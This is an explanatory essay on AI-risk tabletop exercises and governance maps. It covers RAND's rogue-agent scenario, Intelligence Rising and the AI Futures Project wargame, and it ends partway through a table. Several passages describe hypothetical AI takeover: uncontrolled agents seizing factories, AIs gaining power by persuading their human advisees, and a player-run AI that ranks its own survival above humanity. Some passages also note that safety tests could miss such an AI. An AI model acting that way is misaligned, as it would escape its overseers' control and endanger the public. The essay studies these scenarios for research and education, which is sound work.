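# Tabletop exercises and governance maps as ways of explaining AI risk to the public

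## What tabletop exercises and governance maps are

Tabletop exercises and governance maps are ways of explaining the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to people who do not work on it. A tabletop exercise is a facilitator-led discussion in which participants respond to an invented crisis, usually in assigned roles. A governance map is a structured display of which documents, institutions or countries address which AI risks, industries or actors.

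*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, which RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times in 2025 with about a dozen people each time. The participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A briefer tells them that a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who did it. They debate what to recommend. The scenario then moves forward a week. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and the participants discuss what the president should do next. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation.

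The other tool, the governance map, is based on a grid with AI risks down one side and laws and other official documents along the top. Each cell shows how well a document covers a risk. *The MIT AI Governance Map*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses such a grid for more than 1,000 documents. Many of them deal with security holes in AI systems, privacy and transparency, but few deal with the concentration of power or with what happens when many AI systems interact. Because the documents are mostly American and many are only proposals, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating this pattern as representative of AI governance worldwide.

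### The parts of an exercise

The scenario is the invented course of events. In the simplest tabletop exercise, it stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US emergency management agency FEMA, the facilitator also introduces new information partway through, as a written message, a simulated phone call or a video. Each new piece of information, such as the discovery that AI agents were behind the Los Angeles attack, is called an inject.

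Someone then has to decide what the players' decisions lead to, such as whether an order to take every driverless car in the country off the road works. This is called adjudication, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to do it. The facilitator can rule on the outcome, or a separate group of non-players, known as a white cell, can do so. The organisers can also use a matrix that weighs an action against the resources behind it, or write the outcomes in advance. RAND's exercise came close to the last of these, because the attack traces back to rogue agents whatever the players recommended in the first hour. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues run about a race to build advanced AI, facilitators judge open-ended moves on the spot.

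The choice matters because adjudication is one of the points where the organisers' own beliefs affect the exercise. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, worry that a white cell can steer play, in the worst case towards a result the sponsor wanted. Organisers who write the outcomes beforehand still make these judgements, but with no player there to object.

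After the exercise, an after-action report records what happened and what should change. The term covers two different kinds of document. In emergency management, as FEMA describes it, the report lists strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions that the participating organisation is supposed to carry out. RAND's report combines notes from four separate groups and is written for policymakers and the public, and no one in particular is required to act on it.

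A tabletop exercise also differs from a drill, in which staff evacuate the building, and from a full-scale exercise, in which responders may deploy crews and equipment. Participants in a tabletop stay seated, so it can show what people say they would do and where their plans contradict each other, but not whether equipment works. FEMA lists conceptual understanding and "changes in perceptions" among the aims of tabletop exercises, alongside finding faults in plans. Changing how people see a risk has therefore long been an accepted use of the format, at least among emergency planners.

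### Short games and long ones

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three formats. In a decision game, the shortest, participants read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do, and defend their answers. It takes an hour or two, works nearly as well over video, and usually needs no adjudication, since the answers don't affect what comes next. A tabletop exercise takes longer to write and play. Games of Intelligence Rising, for example, have averaged about four and a half hours (almost 200 hours over 43 games). A full-scale wargame lasts for days, occasionally more than a week. It takes months to plan, sometimes a year or more, and often needs a large staff of adjudicators, facilitators and notetakers, but it gives the most detailed picture of how a complicated system behaves.

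The full-scale version is largely impractical for a public audience because very few people will give up a week to learn about AI risk.

People use these labels loosely. RAND's two-hour session with its fixed second half looks a lot like a decision game, though RAND calls it a tabletop exercise. Intelligence Rising has competing teams, which would make it a "game" in FEMA's vocabulary, but its makers also call it a tabletop exercise. Anyone comparing results from two "tabletops" should first check what the participants did.

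### Finding things out and teaching them

In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's gaming centre, divided policy games into four types according to what their sponsors want to learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise these types, and the rogue-agent crisis can illustrate each one.

- A system exploration game would have experts play it so that researchers could see how those experts think the problem fits together and how it might develop.
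- An alternative conditions game would run it more than once, say with and without a direct line to Beijing, and compare the decisions.
- An innovation game would push the players for responses that nobody had thought of.
- An evaluation game would mark what the players did against some standard of a good response.

RAND's AI exercises sit closest to the first type.

All four exist to collect information from the players. In teaching, the organiser already knows something, or thinks they do, and wants the players to learn it. This changes what counts as a good game. Researchers want expert players and surprising results, whereas a teacher has beginners, and a surprise may just mean that the game has gone wrong. Goldblum and Reddie also treat teaching as a separate use, and they warn that in research games people constantly mistake exploring a problem for measuring it. Without a comparison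 run in which one thing differs, a single run shows one possible future but not how likely it is.

Teaching games come in several kinds as well. Writing about military classrooms, Bartels describes mini-games of 10 to 15 minutes that illustrate a single idea, such as why two parties who would both gain from cooperating may fail to. The rules are so tight that students can learn only what the teacher put in. Larger role-playing games let players bring their own experience and learn from one another, and here she sees a real danger: players may come away with lessons that the play has strongly reinforced and that happen to be false. Beginners are the most exposed, because they have less to check the lesson against. She recommends a session afterwards to catch mistakes. (A third kind, built on detailed rules, teaches how a system works, but students can spend much of the time learning the rules.)

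This is awkward for AI because the non-specialist public is by definition the less experienced audience, and role-play is the format on offer. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, observed that people learn from a game by designing it, playing it or analysing the results. Most members of the public will only play a game, and will do so only once.

### Where the format came from

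Tabletop exercises have military origins, including the Kriegsspiel of nineteenth-century Prussia and the games of the US Naval War College, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine. The college's games between the world wars influenced the tactics that dominated the Pacific in World War II, though Bartels stresses that the new ideas came from replaying and varying the games over years, with a permanent staff studying the results. RAND took up gaming in the 1950s, and its paper *A focus on gaming for research* traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a 1961 game.

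Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, pioneered the related method of scenario planning in the 1960s. Planners write out several plausible futures and prepare for each, rather than only for the most likely one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the method became popular in business because the oil company Shell used it around the 1973 oil crisis and came through far better than its rivals. A tabletop exercise in effect puts people in one of these written futures.

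RAND's AI exercises have a more direct predecessor in *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), which examined how Washington would handle the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The three RAND researchers explain why they rejected other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. Questionnaire results would have depended too much on the wording, and the percentages would have looked more precise than they were. The researchers also considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, but rejected it partly because each run might have gone differently, making the groups hard to compare.

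The researchers settled on a three-step exercise in which groups of 6 to 12 act as the president's advisers. The groups begin on the day something changes in the nuclear balance, move to the day after somebody has used a nuclear weapon, and then go back to "the day before", months or years earlier, to ask what policy might have prevented its use. Each step ends with a memo to the president. More than 200 officials, analysts, journalists and others took part, across four scenarios, and the researchers said the results had no statistical relevance.

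Smith and colleagues modeled their AI exercises on this format, so the fixed storyline has a respectable precedent. Some of their sessions also end by working backwards to find how the outcome could have been prevented. A fixed storyline makes groups comparable, but it keeps players from seeing the consequences of their own choices, and people usually praise games largely for showing those consequences.

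The format was already being used for computer security by 1995, when RAND ran a scenario about cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran six times in five months. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) saw it partly as a quick way to teach policymakers the basics of a subject most of them found technically hard. They also noticed that players almost always came to see the threat as larger as the session went on, and that the same had happened to them. The players may have been learning, or several hours with any alarming story may have had the same effect. The researchers relied on their own impressions and had no comparison group that spent the time on something else.

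### What goes into a map

Unlike a tabletop exercise, which has players and a plot, a governance map is built from a collection of documents, a taxonomy (a fixed set of categories) and a rule for deciding when a document covers a category. The MIT map uses documents from an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards at Georgetown University. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, applies the rule.

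A map's categories determine which questions a reader can use it to answer. MIT's main categories are risks, so a reader can check whether anything addresses the loss of privacy, for example. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) discusses a different map, which plots policy instruments against themes such as transparency, safety and accountability. That map suits an official working out which disclosure rules overlap, but it is less useful to someone who has just read about rogue AI agents and wants to know whether anyone is in charge of them.

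It is also easy to read too much into a filled cell. It means that a text addresses a risk, but that text may be a bill that never passed. At a meeting about the second map in April 2026, participants similarly said that what a type of instrument should do may not match what it does in practice. Tanner and colleagues report that participants most often asked for the map to be kept up to date, because the landscape can change within a week.

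### Making a risk legible

Both tools are meant to make AI risk "legible", a term the political scientist James C. Scott used in an essay for Cato Unbound to describe how states simplify local life so that they can govern it. Such simplification leaves out things that matter, as when officials who saw forests as timber missed the food, shelter and medicines in them. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai calls a problem legible when company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may allow it despite an illegible one.

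Both senses are about people with power. An ordinary person needs a slightly different one, in which a risk is legible if she can say what might happen, who would decide, and what she could do herself.

Each tool meets part of that standard. The RAND exercise shows vividly what might happen and fairly well who would decide, at least inside the White House, but it offers little on the last point. A teacher who spent two hours playing Treasury Secretary would have practised choices that teachers never face. (RAND's players were officials and analysts, so this is no criticism of the exercise as RAND used it.) A map can help show who decides, and a good one might show a reader where to send a complaint, but it doesn't show how a crisis would unfold. Scott's point about drawbacks applies to both tools, since a scenario follows one course of events out of very many and a cell in a map reduces a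 whole law to a score.

### Six outcomes to keep apart

"It worked" can mean at least six things.

| Outcome | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | People found the session or the map engaging | A feedback form |
| Knowledge | They can state something correct that they could not state before | A quiz with right answers |
| Belief | They think the risk more or less likely, serious or close to their own lives | The same questions before and after, put also to people who did not take part |
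| Intention | They plan to do something | A stated plan |
| Action | They do it | A record of behaviour weeks or months later |
| Change in an organisation | A plan, budget, job or rule is different | Documents, and conduct in the next crisis |

Feedback forms are the easiest of these to collect, but their results are easily mistaken for the kind of evidence in the next row of the table. *Simulating three foreign policy decision making models with 13 Days*, a study of classroom games, cites earlier research in which simulations raised students' self-reported learning. But students who enjoyed a simulation may well report that they learned a lot even if they didn't, so the study used a quiz as well as a survey.

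Knowledge does not guarantee belief either. A player can recite every step of the rogue-agent scenario and still think it far-fetched. Beliefs can also change without any gain in knowledge, as with the false lessons that worry Bartels. Someone who is convinced of the danger may see nothing useful to do about it, and so form no intention to act. Those who do form one may not follow through once they return to their normal routines.

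Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enabling change* (2022), on strategy games about the environment, describes three steps that must happen in order: the session takes place, it changes how participants think, and they act on what they learned. Losses at each step add up quickly. If 60 of 100 players change their minds, a third of those 60 form a plan, and a third of the planners carry it out, fewer than seven people have acted, even though the organisers could truthfully report a 60 per cent success rate.

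An exercise can change an organisation without changing any player's mind, if the after-action report reaches someone with a budget. More often, probably, players leave with a sound lesson but no authority to apply it. In the years before COVID-19, American security officials and experts held several prominent pandemic exercises. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, notes that these often anticipated events in the real pandemic, including the policy obstacles that the government later met. In his account, the exercises neither spurred the country to prepare nor guided its response.

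## The case for learning AI risk by playing through it

Most people who design AI tabletop exercises believe that someone will accept a strange future more readily after acting in it than after hearing an argument for it. For example, the *Intelligence Rising* page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge lists the game's first aim as making "radically transformative AI" and its risks feel more plausible. The term means AI that changes society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

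After 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the approach works. They write that they did not know at the start whether players' beliefs could change much, and that they have since seen big changes. In their view a game gives players a concrete path from the present to a very different world, and this often conveys the size and speed of the change better than abstract discussion does. Playing also makes the subject respectable. Professionals who would hesitate to raise it at work, because it sounds too speculative, can discuss it openly after spending an afternoon inside it. All of this rests on what facilitators noticed during and just after games, as they say themselves. (They have surveyed players too, but measured belief change is a separate matter.)

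A game may persuade people to take a risk seriously when an argument would not. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites a 1974 finding by H. A. DeWeerd that readers tended to reject any forecast that differed from their own, yet accepted equally odd events, such as Pearl Harbor, once they had happened. A player whose decisions have just started a war in the game has something a little like a memory of it, so she may be slower to dismiss the idea.

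The gap between being persuaded of a danger and feeling it also exists outside games. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account by someone who had read about AI risk for years and found a well-known 2022 list of reasons for pessimism convincing, but did little about it. The danger started to feel real only after an actual incident, which the post calls "the Hugging Face / OpenAI swarm thing". This is one person's testimony, and it supports only half of the designers' case. Experience did what argument had not, but it was experience of a real event, and players know that a game is made up. Real incidents probably teach people more effectively than games do, and if so, games are most useful for dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

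### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, got the idea for the game in 2017 from a three-person role-play in Oxford, which CSER says did not end well. For the first two years the game had almost no rules. More than 30 events drew between 3 and 70 people each. Players took roles ranging from presidents to campaigners and did whatever they liked, and the facilitator decided what happened. One game reached 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, people mostly content on a universal basic income, and China about to settle 10,000 citizens on Mars. The free format let players explore many possibilities, but the games had so little in common that it was hard to find patterns. In September 2019 the team turned the role-play into a structured game.

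The structured version has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, at first Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Each turn stands for two years and runs roughly as follows.

1. The teams negotiate. They can offer each other money, secrets, treaties or threats.
2. Each team picks two policy actions and describes them in its own words. A government might tax a company, blockade an island or offer visas to researchers.
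3. Each team also decides which AI research to pursue. It chooses from a technology tree, a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones and each discovery makes certain products possible.
4. A team may keep either decision secret, in which case only the facilitator learns of it.
5. The facilitator works out the results of everyone's moves at the same time and describes the new state of the world.

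Each team has four strength scores: soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. Teams spend these on their actions, and the facilitator weighs them when deciding whether an action succeeds, often using dice. In the first structured version, teams also rolled dice to determine research results, with one die for each unit of AI "talent" they had put into a project.

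Two of these rules matter most. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, so a president who uses one on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI safety that turn, however much she cares about it. Teams also commit to their actions before they know what the others have done, so nobody can wait to see whether a rival keeps a promise.

The team changed the game again when the pandemic forced it online in 2020. The technology tree had offered so many options that some players chose at random, so the designers cut it to two lanes with numbered levels. One lane covers AI that understands language and builds a picture of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complicated environments. They added "concerns", which are harmful side effects of new AI products, such as disinformation, that persist unless somebody spends an action on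 them. They also wrote down what each team has to do to win and when everybody loses together. A measure of global stability starts at 7 out of 10. Teams that reach the top level can build radically transformative AI, and then roll dice to find out whether it is safe. In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which lays out possible AI regulations much as the technology tree lays out discoveries. They based it on the growing research on how to govern advanced AI. CSER now lists five versions, including a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups.

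The designers also made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly for drama and partly so that players would conclude that progress might be quicker than they had thought. Avin and colleagues write that facilitators point out this bias in every debrief. Five years later the designers found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace had been closer to the truth than they had intended. The lesson about speed was therefore sound, but a player in 2020 could not have known that from the game.

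### A turn with invented numbers

A small example shows how these rules can produce a race that no team wants. It uses invented numbers and a much simpler version of the rules.

Suppose Alphabet and Tencent are both one turn away from radically transformative AI. Each has six units of talent to divide between capability research, which speeds its own progress, and safety research, which both companies can use. Whoever does more capability research this turn builds the AI, and a coin flip breaks a tie. A player then rolls a ten-sided die, and the AI is safe on a 1 or 2. Each unit of safety research by either company adds another safe number.

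During the negotiation, the two chief executives agree to split their talent evenly, with three units on each kind of research. They then return to their tables and secretly write down their real allocations. Each can keep the promise ("split") or put all six units into capabilities ("sprint").

| Alphabet | Tencent | Chance that the AI is safe | Chance that Alphabet wins and the AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
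| Splits | Splits | 80% | 40% |
| Sprints | Splits | 50% | 50% |
| Splits | Sprints | 50% | 0% |
| Sprints | Sprints | 20% | 10% |

Alphabet's team looks at the last column. If Tencent keeps its word, sprinting raises Alphabet's chance of a safe win from 40 to 50 per cent. If Tencent cheats, sprinting raises it from zero to 10 per cent. Sprinting is better either way, and Tencent's team, which has the same numbers, reaches the same conclusion. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both teams sprint and end the turn level, as they would have if both had kept the agreement, but the chance of a disaster is 80 per cent instead of 20.

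Meanwhile, the American team has used its two actions on disinformation and an election. The Chinese team has used one action to spy on Alphabet, and now knows that Alphabet broke the deal. It doesn't know whether Alphabet's AI will be safe, but it knows an American company will own it, so a strike on Alphabet's data centres begins to look like self-defence.

The designers most want people to learn that none of these players is reckless or stupid. But the result depends on what the players are trying to achieve. A chief executive who cared only that the AI was safe, whoever built it, would never sprint, since splitting gives the higher number in the third column whatever the other company does. The players race because the victory conditions make winning their goal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. One player of an early online game objected that either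 a single side could win or everyone could lose, with no way for all the teams to win together. Playing the game can't show whether real executives and presidents are more like that chief executive or more like players who want to win.

### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues have published the fullest account of what people do under these rules. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, excluding those with the policy tree. The evidence comes from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They could fill in a form about the main events after each game, and did so for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run the games, gave each facilitator his own forms as a reminder. Each then separately answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know, which storylines and behaviours keep recurring,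 and how running the games had changed his mind. Saeri afterwards led the three in grouping their answers on virtual sticky notes.

The findings are therefore largely three people's recollections, sorted with some care. Few include a count, and most use phrases such as "often" or "in quite a few games" instead.

When research is public, the companies almost always end up racing. They spend much of the game telling both governments that safety is important, but they assign most of their researchers to capabilities and turn to safety late, sometimes while asking governments to pay for it. More than one team often reaches the top of the technology tree on the last turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe result gives everyone a bad ending.

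Governments mostly react to the harms of the last generation of products while the companies are already building the next. Some government players are still working on misinformation when a company is about to automate much of the economy. Global stability typically falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. American elections come every second turn, take up attention, and can undo agreements.

Theft is among the most common events in these games. Teams steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or research secrets, and the victims often find out only near the end that they have lost their lead. In quite a few games, the side behind attacks the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few, somebody uses nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China invades Taiwan for its chip factories, which slows AI development but doesn't stop it.

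A few games produce a treaty to slow down or to build the technology jointly. The facilitator then asks each party in private whether it will comply, and usually at least one does not. Still, the better endings nearly always involved cooperation between states. Players who paused development before reaching human-level AI also often avoided catastrophe, though the facilitators wonder how realistic such pauses are.

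The most striking result, and the closest to a count, is that no team ready to deploy radically transformative AI ever held it back over safety, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance can't explain this, because many of the players worked on AI or were training to. Perhaps, as the designers would say, the pressure of a race overrides even what well-informed people believe. But players may also have deployed because it was the last turn of a long afternoon, the penalty for an unsafe AI was a gloomy closing speech, and people generally want to see how the dice land. The study can't separate these explanations. A future version of the game could try to separate them by making players lose something they cared about, such as a prize, if the AI turned out to be unsafe.

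The facilitators' own views also shifted. They became more worried that a state losing the race would start a war. They also became more accepting of China "winning", particularly under an agreement that protected Western countries' independence, because players on the Chinese team tended to take safety at least as seriously as those on the American team. The evidence for this second shift looks weak. The players were mostly European and American, so the facilitators were seeing how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. The same paper notes that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles and that a confident portrayal may not be accurate.

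One online game included nearly everything on the list. The American team spent six years of game time securing an international agreement to stop most capability research. China signed it while quietly building up its cyber power. When the Americans noticed how far ahead China was, they agreed to let Alphabet violate the agreement by developing cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China still won, spent years checking its AI, and then used it to set up a worldwide communist government.

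One of the American players wrote afterwards about the moment when the plan failed. The team had already used both of its actions and had about two minutes to respond, which he spent pulling his hair. He had started the game wanting cooperation above everything, and it unnerved him how easily he had given it up for a slim chance of winning. He said he had never had a gut sense of how such mistakes happen until he made one. Designers have this kind of testimony in mind when they say that playing works.

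### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far exceed human ability. The project's *About Us* page describes a tabletop exercise that the group has run more than 30 times. Players have included journalists, congressional staff, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The exercise is for 8 to 14 people and officially takes four hours.

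The exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they think their forecast isn't anywhere near robust beyond that point. They also think governments are unlikely to step in before then but will consider extreme measures afterwards.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has written about playing an AI tabletop exercise in 2025 with about a dozen people. One person played the president of the United States, another played the chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety field. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at building its successors.

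Adler played the AI, a role that Intelligence Rising's four teams do not include. Dice set the AI's goals at the start of this exercise, and a player has to pursue them for the rest of the game, whereas in Intelligence Rising a die roll at the end decides whether the technology is safe. The goals are rolled because nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its makers intend, so the outcome is partly luck. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

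The AI Futures Project says that no two sessions go the same way, but most end with superintelligence, an AI far beyond any human, which follows human intentions in only some games. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few games have ended in a third world war. These endings are a poor guide to how likely each outcome is, since every game starts from the same forecast. Later players may also be given earlier players' ideas as part of the background, because more than a dozen early exercises informed the writing of *AI 2027*, which now supplies the opening for new players.

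The organisers have also tried changing the starting assumptions. In one variant, the American government is unusually competent and frightened of AI, and leads an agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government has those qualities while everyone else behaves as expected, and the AIs won easily. Someone who played both attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States was ahead, so it could offer China a share of the future in return for a pause, whereas China had nothing to offer an American government that thought it was winning. Changing one assumption at a time is a sensible way to look for ideas like this, but each variant was played only once, so the particular players or the dice could account for the result.

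*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* sets out a more ambitious plan, in which language models would play the other characters and no facilitator would be needed. The team hopes that millions of people will eventually play. The proposal reports positive reviews of the in-person exercise, which are evidence that players enjoyed it and perhaps that they found it useful.

### What players say they learned

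In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the longer account of his afternoon, Adler says he gained the point of view of a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, as it tries to get its way. He also acknowledges that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. The other players may have come away underrating the danger because they faced a clever human with only a few minutes to think. They may also have overrated it if the rules let the AI succeed at things that would fail in reality.

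The person who played both variants worried about the second possibility. The AIs in those games gained power largely through persuasion. Everyone who mattered had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited each quarrel between humans. The player came away thinking that companies' safety tests look for blatant misbehaviour and could miss an AI that seeks power while keeping to some ethical limits. But the player was unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the game. The player also thought China had little time to act, because the game starts about nine months before superintelligence, but an organiser thought China could have played more boldly.

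The lesson about safety tests is an argument that anybody can check without playing. The lesson about persuasion depends on a number somebody chose for how persuasive the AI is, and playing the game again would not make that number more accurate.

Another complaint is that longer games may not teach more. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, a live game by D. Scott Phoenix in which about 40 people play AI companies, investors, the Chinese government and others. A commenter on the post who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise remembered the first taking an hour and a half and the second more than six hours, and thought they had taught about the same amount. The commenter also wished that either game could respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but in practice everything depended on quick rulings by an overworked game master.

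Gruetzemacher disagrees about length. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), he says his team has spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work", though an abbreviated version of about three hours does exist. He also finds that people who play online lose interest or start answering email, which is a concern for a version meant to reach millions. The disagreement over length is one designer's judgement against one player's. Length matters a good deal because a 90-minute game can reach several times as many people for the same effort. Researchers could easily test its effect by randomly assigning people to the short or the long version and giving them the same quiz a month later.

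*AGI Animals Wargame* may offer the most useful testimony on what outsiders learn from these games. It reports on a session in Warsaw in September 2025, where 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played through the arrival of AGI. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode animal welfare. Mass mobilisation, a standard tactic of the movement, struggled against political crackdowns and governments preoccupied with the threat of war.

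These players were experts in something other than AI, and they tested their own movement's plans against it. The exercise therefore comes much closer to showing players what they could do themselves, a part of explaining risk that games about presidents tend to leave out. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they built their game around powerful actors and suggest adapting it for people with less power. The lesson from Warsaw depends on the scenario, though. If the facilitator had expected less war, the same 19 people would have left with more faith in mass mobilisation.

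### Why playing might work

Designers offer several explanations of how a game could change someone's mind, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Taking another actor's point of view has the most research behind it. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting what people in a conflict will decide. Experts and novices both predicted very poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. When people played the roles and interacted, their groups' decisions matched the real ones much more closely, probably because one person cannot work out alone how several opponents will keep reacting to each other.

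This is good evidence that role-play can improve a forecast. It is weaker evidence that role-play leaves each player understanding the other side better, which is what the designers of AI games need. The group's decision can be accurate even if no member can explain why. Researchers could also check those forecasts against what had happened, which they can't yet do for a race to superintelligence.

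Playing a role changes how people think, but other studies that Avin and colleagues cite suggest that it may do so by making them partisan. Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people identical data and got different forecasts depending on the role each person played. Babcock and colleagues found that players read the same briefing in ways that favoured their own side. Someone who spends four hours as the head of an AI company might come to understand why companies race, or to think that racing is reasonable. Rotating the roles would help, but it would make the game longer.

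There is much less evidence that time pressure helps players learn. Avin and colleagues want players to face momentous decisions in the first person, with too little information and time, and they report that feedback suggests this stands out for players. The American player's two minutes of panic are a vivid example. But people learn badly when they are rushed, and neither team has compared hurried players with unhurried ones. A debrief with time to think presumably matters for this reason, and Avin and colleagues treat it as crucial. They use it to reveal the secret moves, ask what surprised people, and let players dispute the facilitator's rulings.

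The central argument is that people learn from seeing their own choices do harm. *Rehearsing the Future*, by the makers of a digital exercise about an election crisis, describes consequences that "ripple outward across entire systems", and blames poor coordination for failures in real crises from pandemics to cyberattacks. Avin and colleagues hope that players will learn from simulated mistakes and so avoid real ones. This is plausible, and the American player's regret fits it well, but so far it is only an assertion. If it is true, players should learn more from Intelligence Rising, where their decisions change the outcome, than from an exercise with a fixed storyline, like RAND's. An organiser could test this by running one scenario both ways, with half the groups getting a fixed ending and half getting the ending they had caused.

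## The case for exercises as crisis preparation

Some people who run AI exercises see them as similar to fire drills, which are useful if somebody discovers that the back door is locked and unlocks it. They want to find gaps in plans, such as a decision that nobody has the authority to make, or two departments that each expect the other to act. When the US cybersecurity agency held its first AI exercise in June 2024, participants concluded that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Players may also leave more or less worried about AI, but on this view that is a side effect.

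The designers of Intelligence Rising set themselves a different standard. A player who finds the scenario silly can still notice that nobody knows how to reach the company that runs the data centre. False lessons also do less harm, because the organisation needs that phone number however persuasive future AIs turn out to be. They can still do some harm, since an organisation that rehearses the wrong crisis may spend its money on gaps that matter less.

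### Why RAND expects policy to come from crises

RAND has made this case at length for the US government. Smith and colleagues point out that AGI doesn't exist yet and that researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Its effects could be very large, but nobody can say which will come first or what form they will take. They therefore expect policy to develop mainly as officials respond to one crisis after another, rather than through policies adopted beforehand. Officials can still prepare by practising on invented crises, noting what they wished they had known or been able to do, and starting work on it now.

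In *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs the RAND division responsible for this work, explains that choosing a policy in advance is hard because a policy that reduces one danger can make another worse. A government programme to build AGI first, on the model of the Manhattan Project, makes sense to someone whose main concern is keeping America's lead, but it might push China into a race and make the world less stable. A moratorium until developers can control the technology would reduce the danger of a rogue AI, but it could let China or another country get ahead and perhaps turn AGI into a weapon. Asked what he expects over the next five years, Mitre says he doesn't know.

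The argument does not depend on any particular forecast, which probably helps persuade officials who disagree about AI. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that national security leaders, whether bullish or bearish about the technology, should be ready for AI events to force decisions on them this decade.

But if the future is too uncertain to legislate for, it may also be too uncertain to rehearse. Richard Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction, and RAND can reply that a scenario doesn't have to be as accurate as a law. A law has to specify who must do what, whereas a scenario only has to make players want the information and tools they would want in a real crisis. After almost any large cyberattack, for example, officials will want to know who did it. This reply works for needs that come up in many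 scenarios but is much weaker for a need that comes up in only one, which is partly why RAND plans to compare results across scenarios.

Preparing for crises is also less distinct from making policy in advance than the argument suggests. Some of RAND's players wanted off switches physically built into robots and vehicles. Manufacturers, including foreign ones, would have to install these years before an attack, and would probably do so only if a law required it. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that the tools for a crisis have to exist long before the crisis does. The exercises therefore make more sense as a way to choose early policies than as a substitute for them.

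### Two hours and two turns

RAND calls its platform for these exercises Infinite Potential. Every scenario uses the same two-hour format as the rogue-agent crisis, with 10 to 16 players. The facilitator often plays the national security adviser, who has called the other officials together. The role-play is light, so someone playing the Treasury Secretary speaks for the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate the real one. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume the world is otherwise much as it is today.

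In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, what it could do, and what might follow. The second turn has the same format, but the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. At the end, the facilitator asks players what they now think of their first decisions.

Notetakers listen for issues, capabilities and playbooks. An issue is a question players have to settle before they can decide what to do, such as who launched an attack. A capability is something they wish the government could do, such as tracing an AI agent to its owner. A playbook is a plan they wish somebody had already written, such as one for shutting down vulnerable power stations without cutting off hospitals.

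RAND kept the format light so that it could run each scenario many times with different people. Since nobody knows which kinds of expertise an AGI crisis would require, involving a variety of people seems worth some loss of depth.

### The Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins with an unexplained cyberattack and deaths in Los Angeles. Its four runs had 50 players, 33 of whom were analysts rather than current or former officials.

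All four groups argued about who had done it, because the answer changed almost everything else.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
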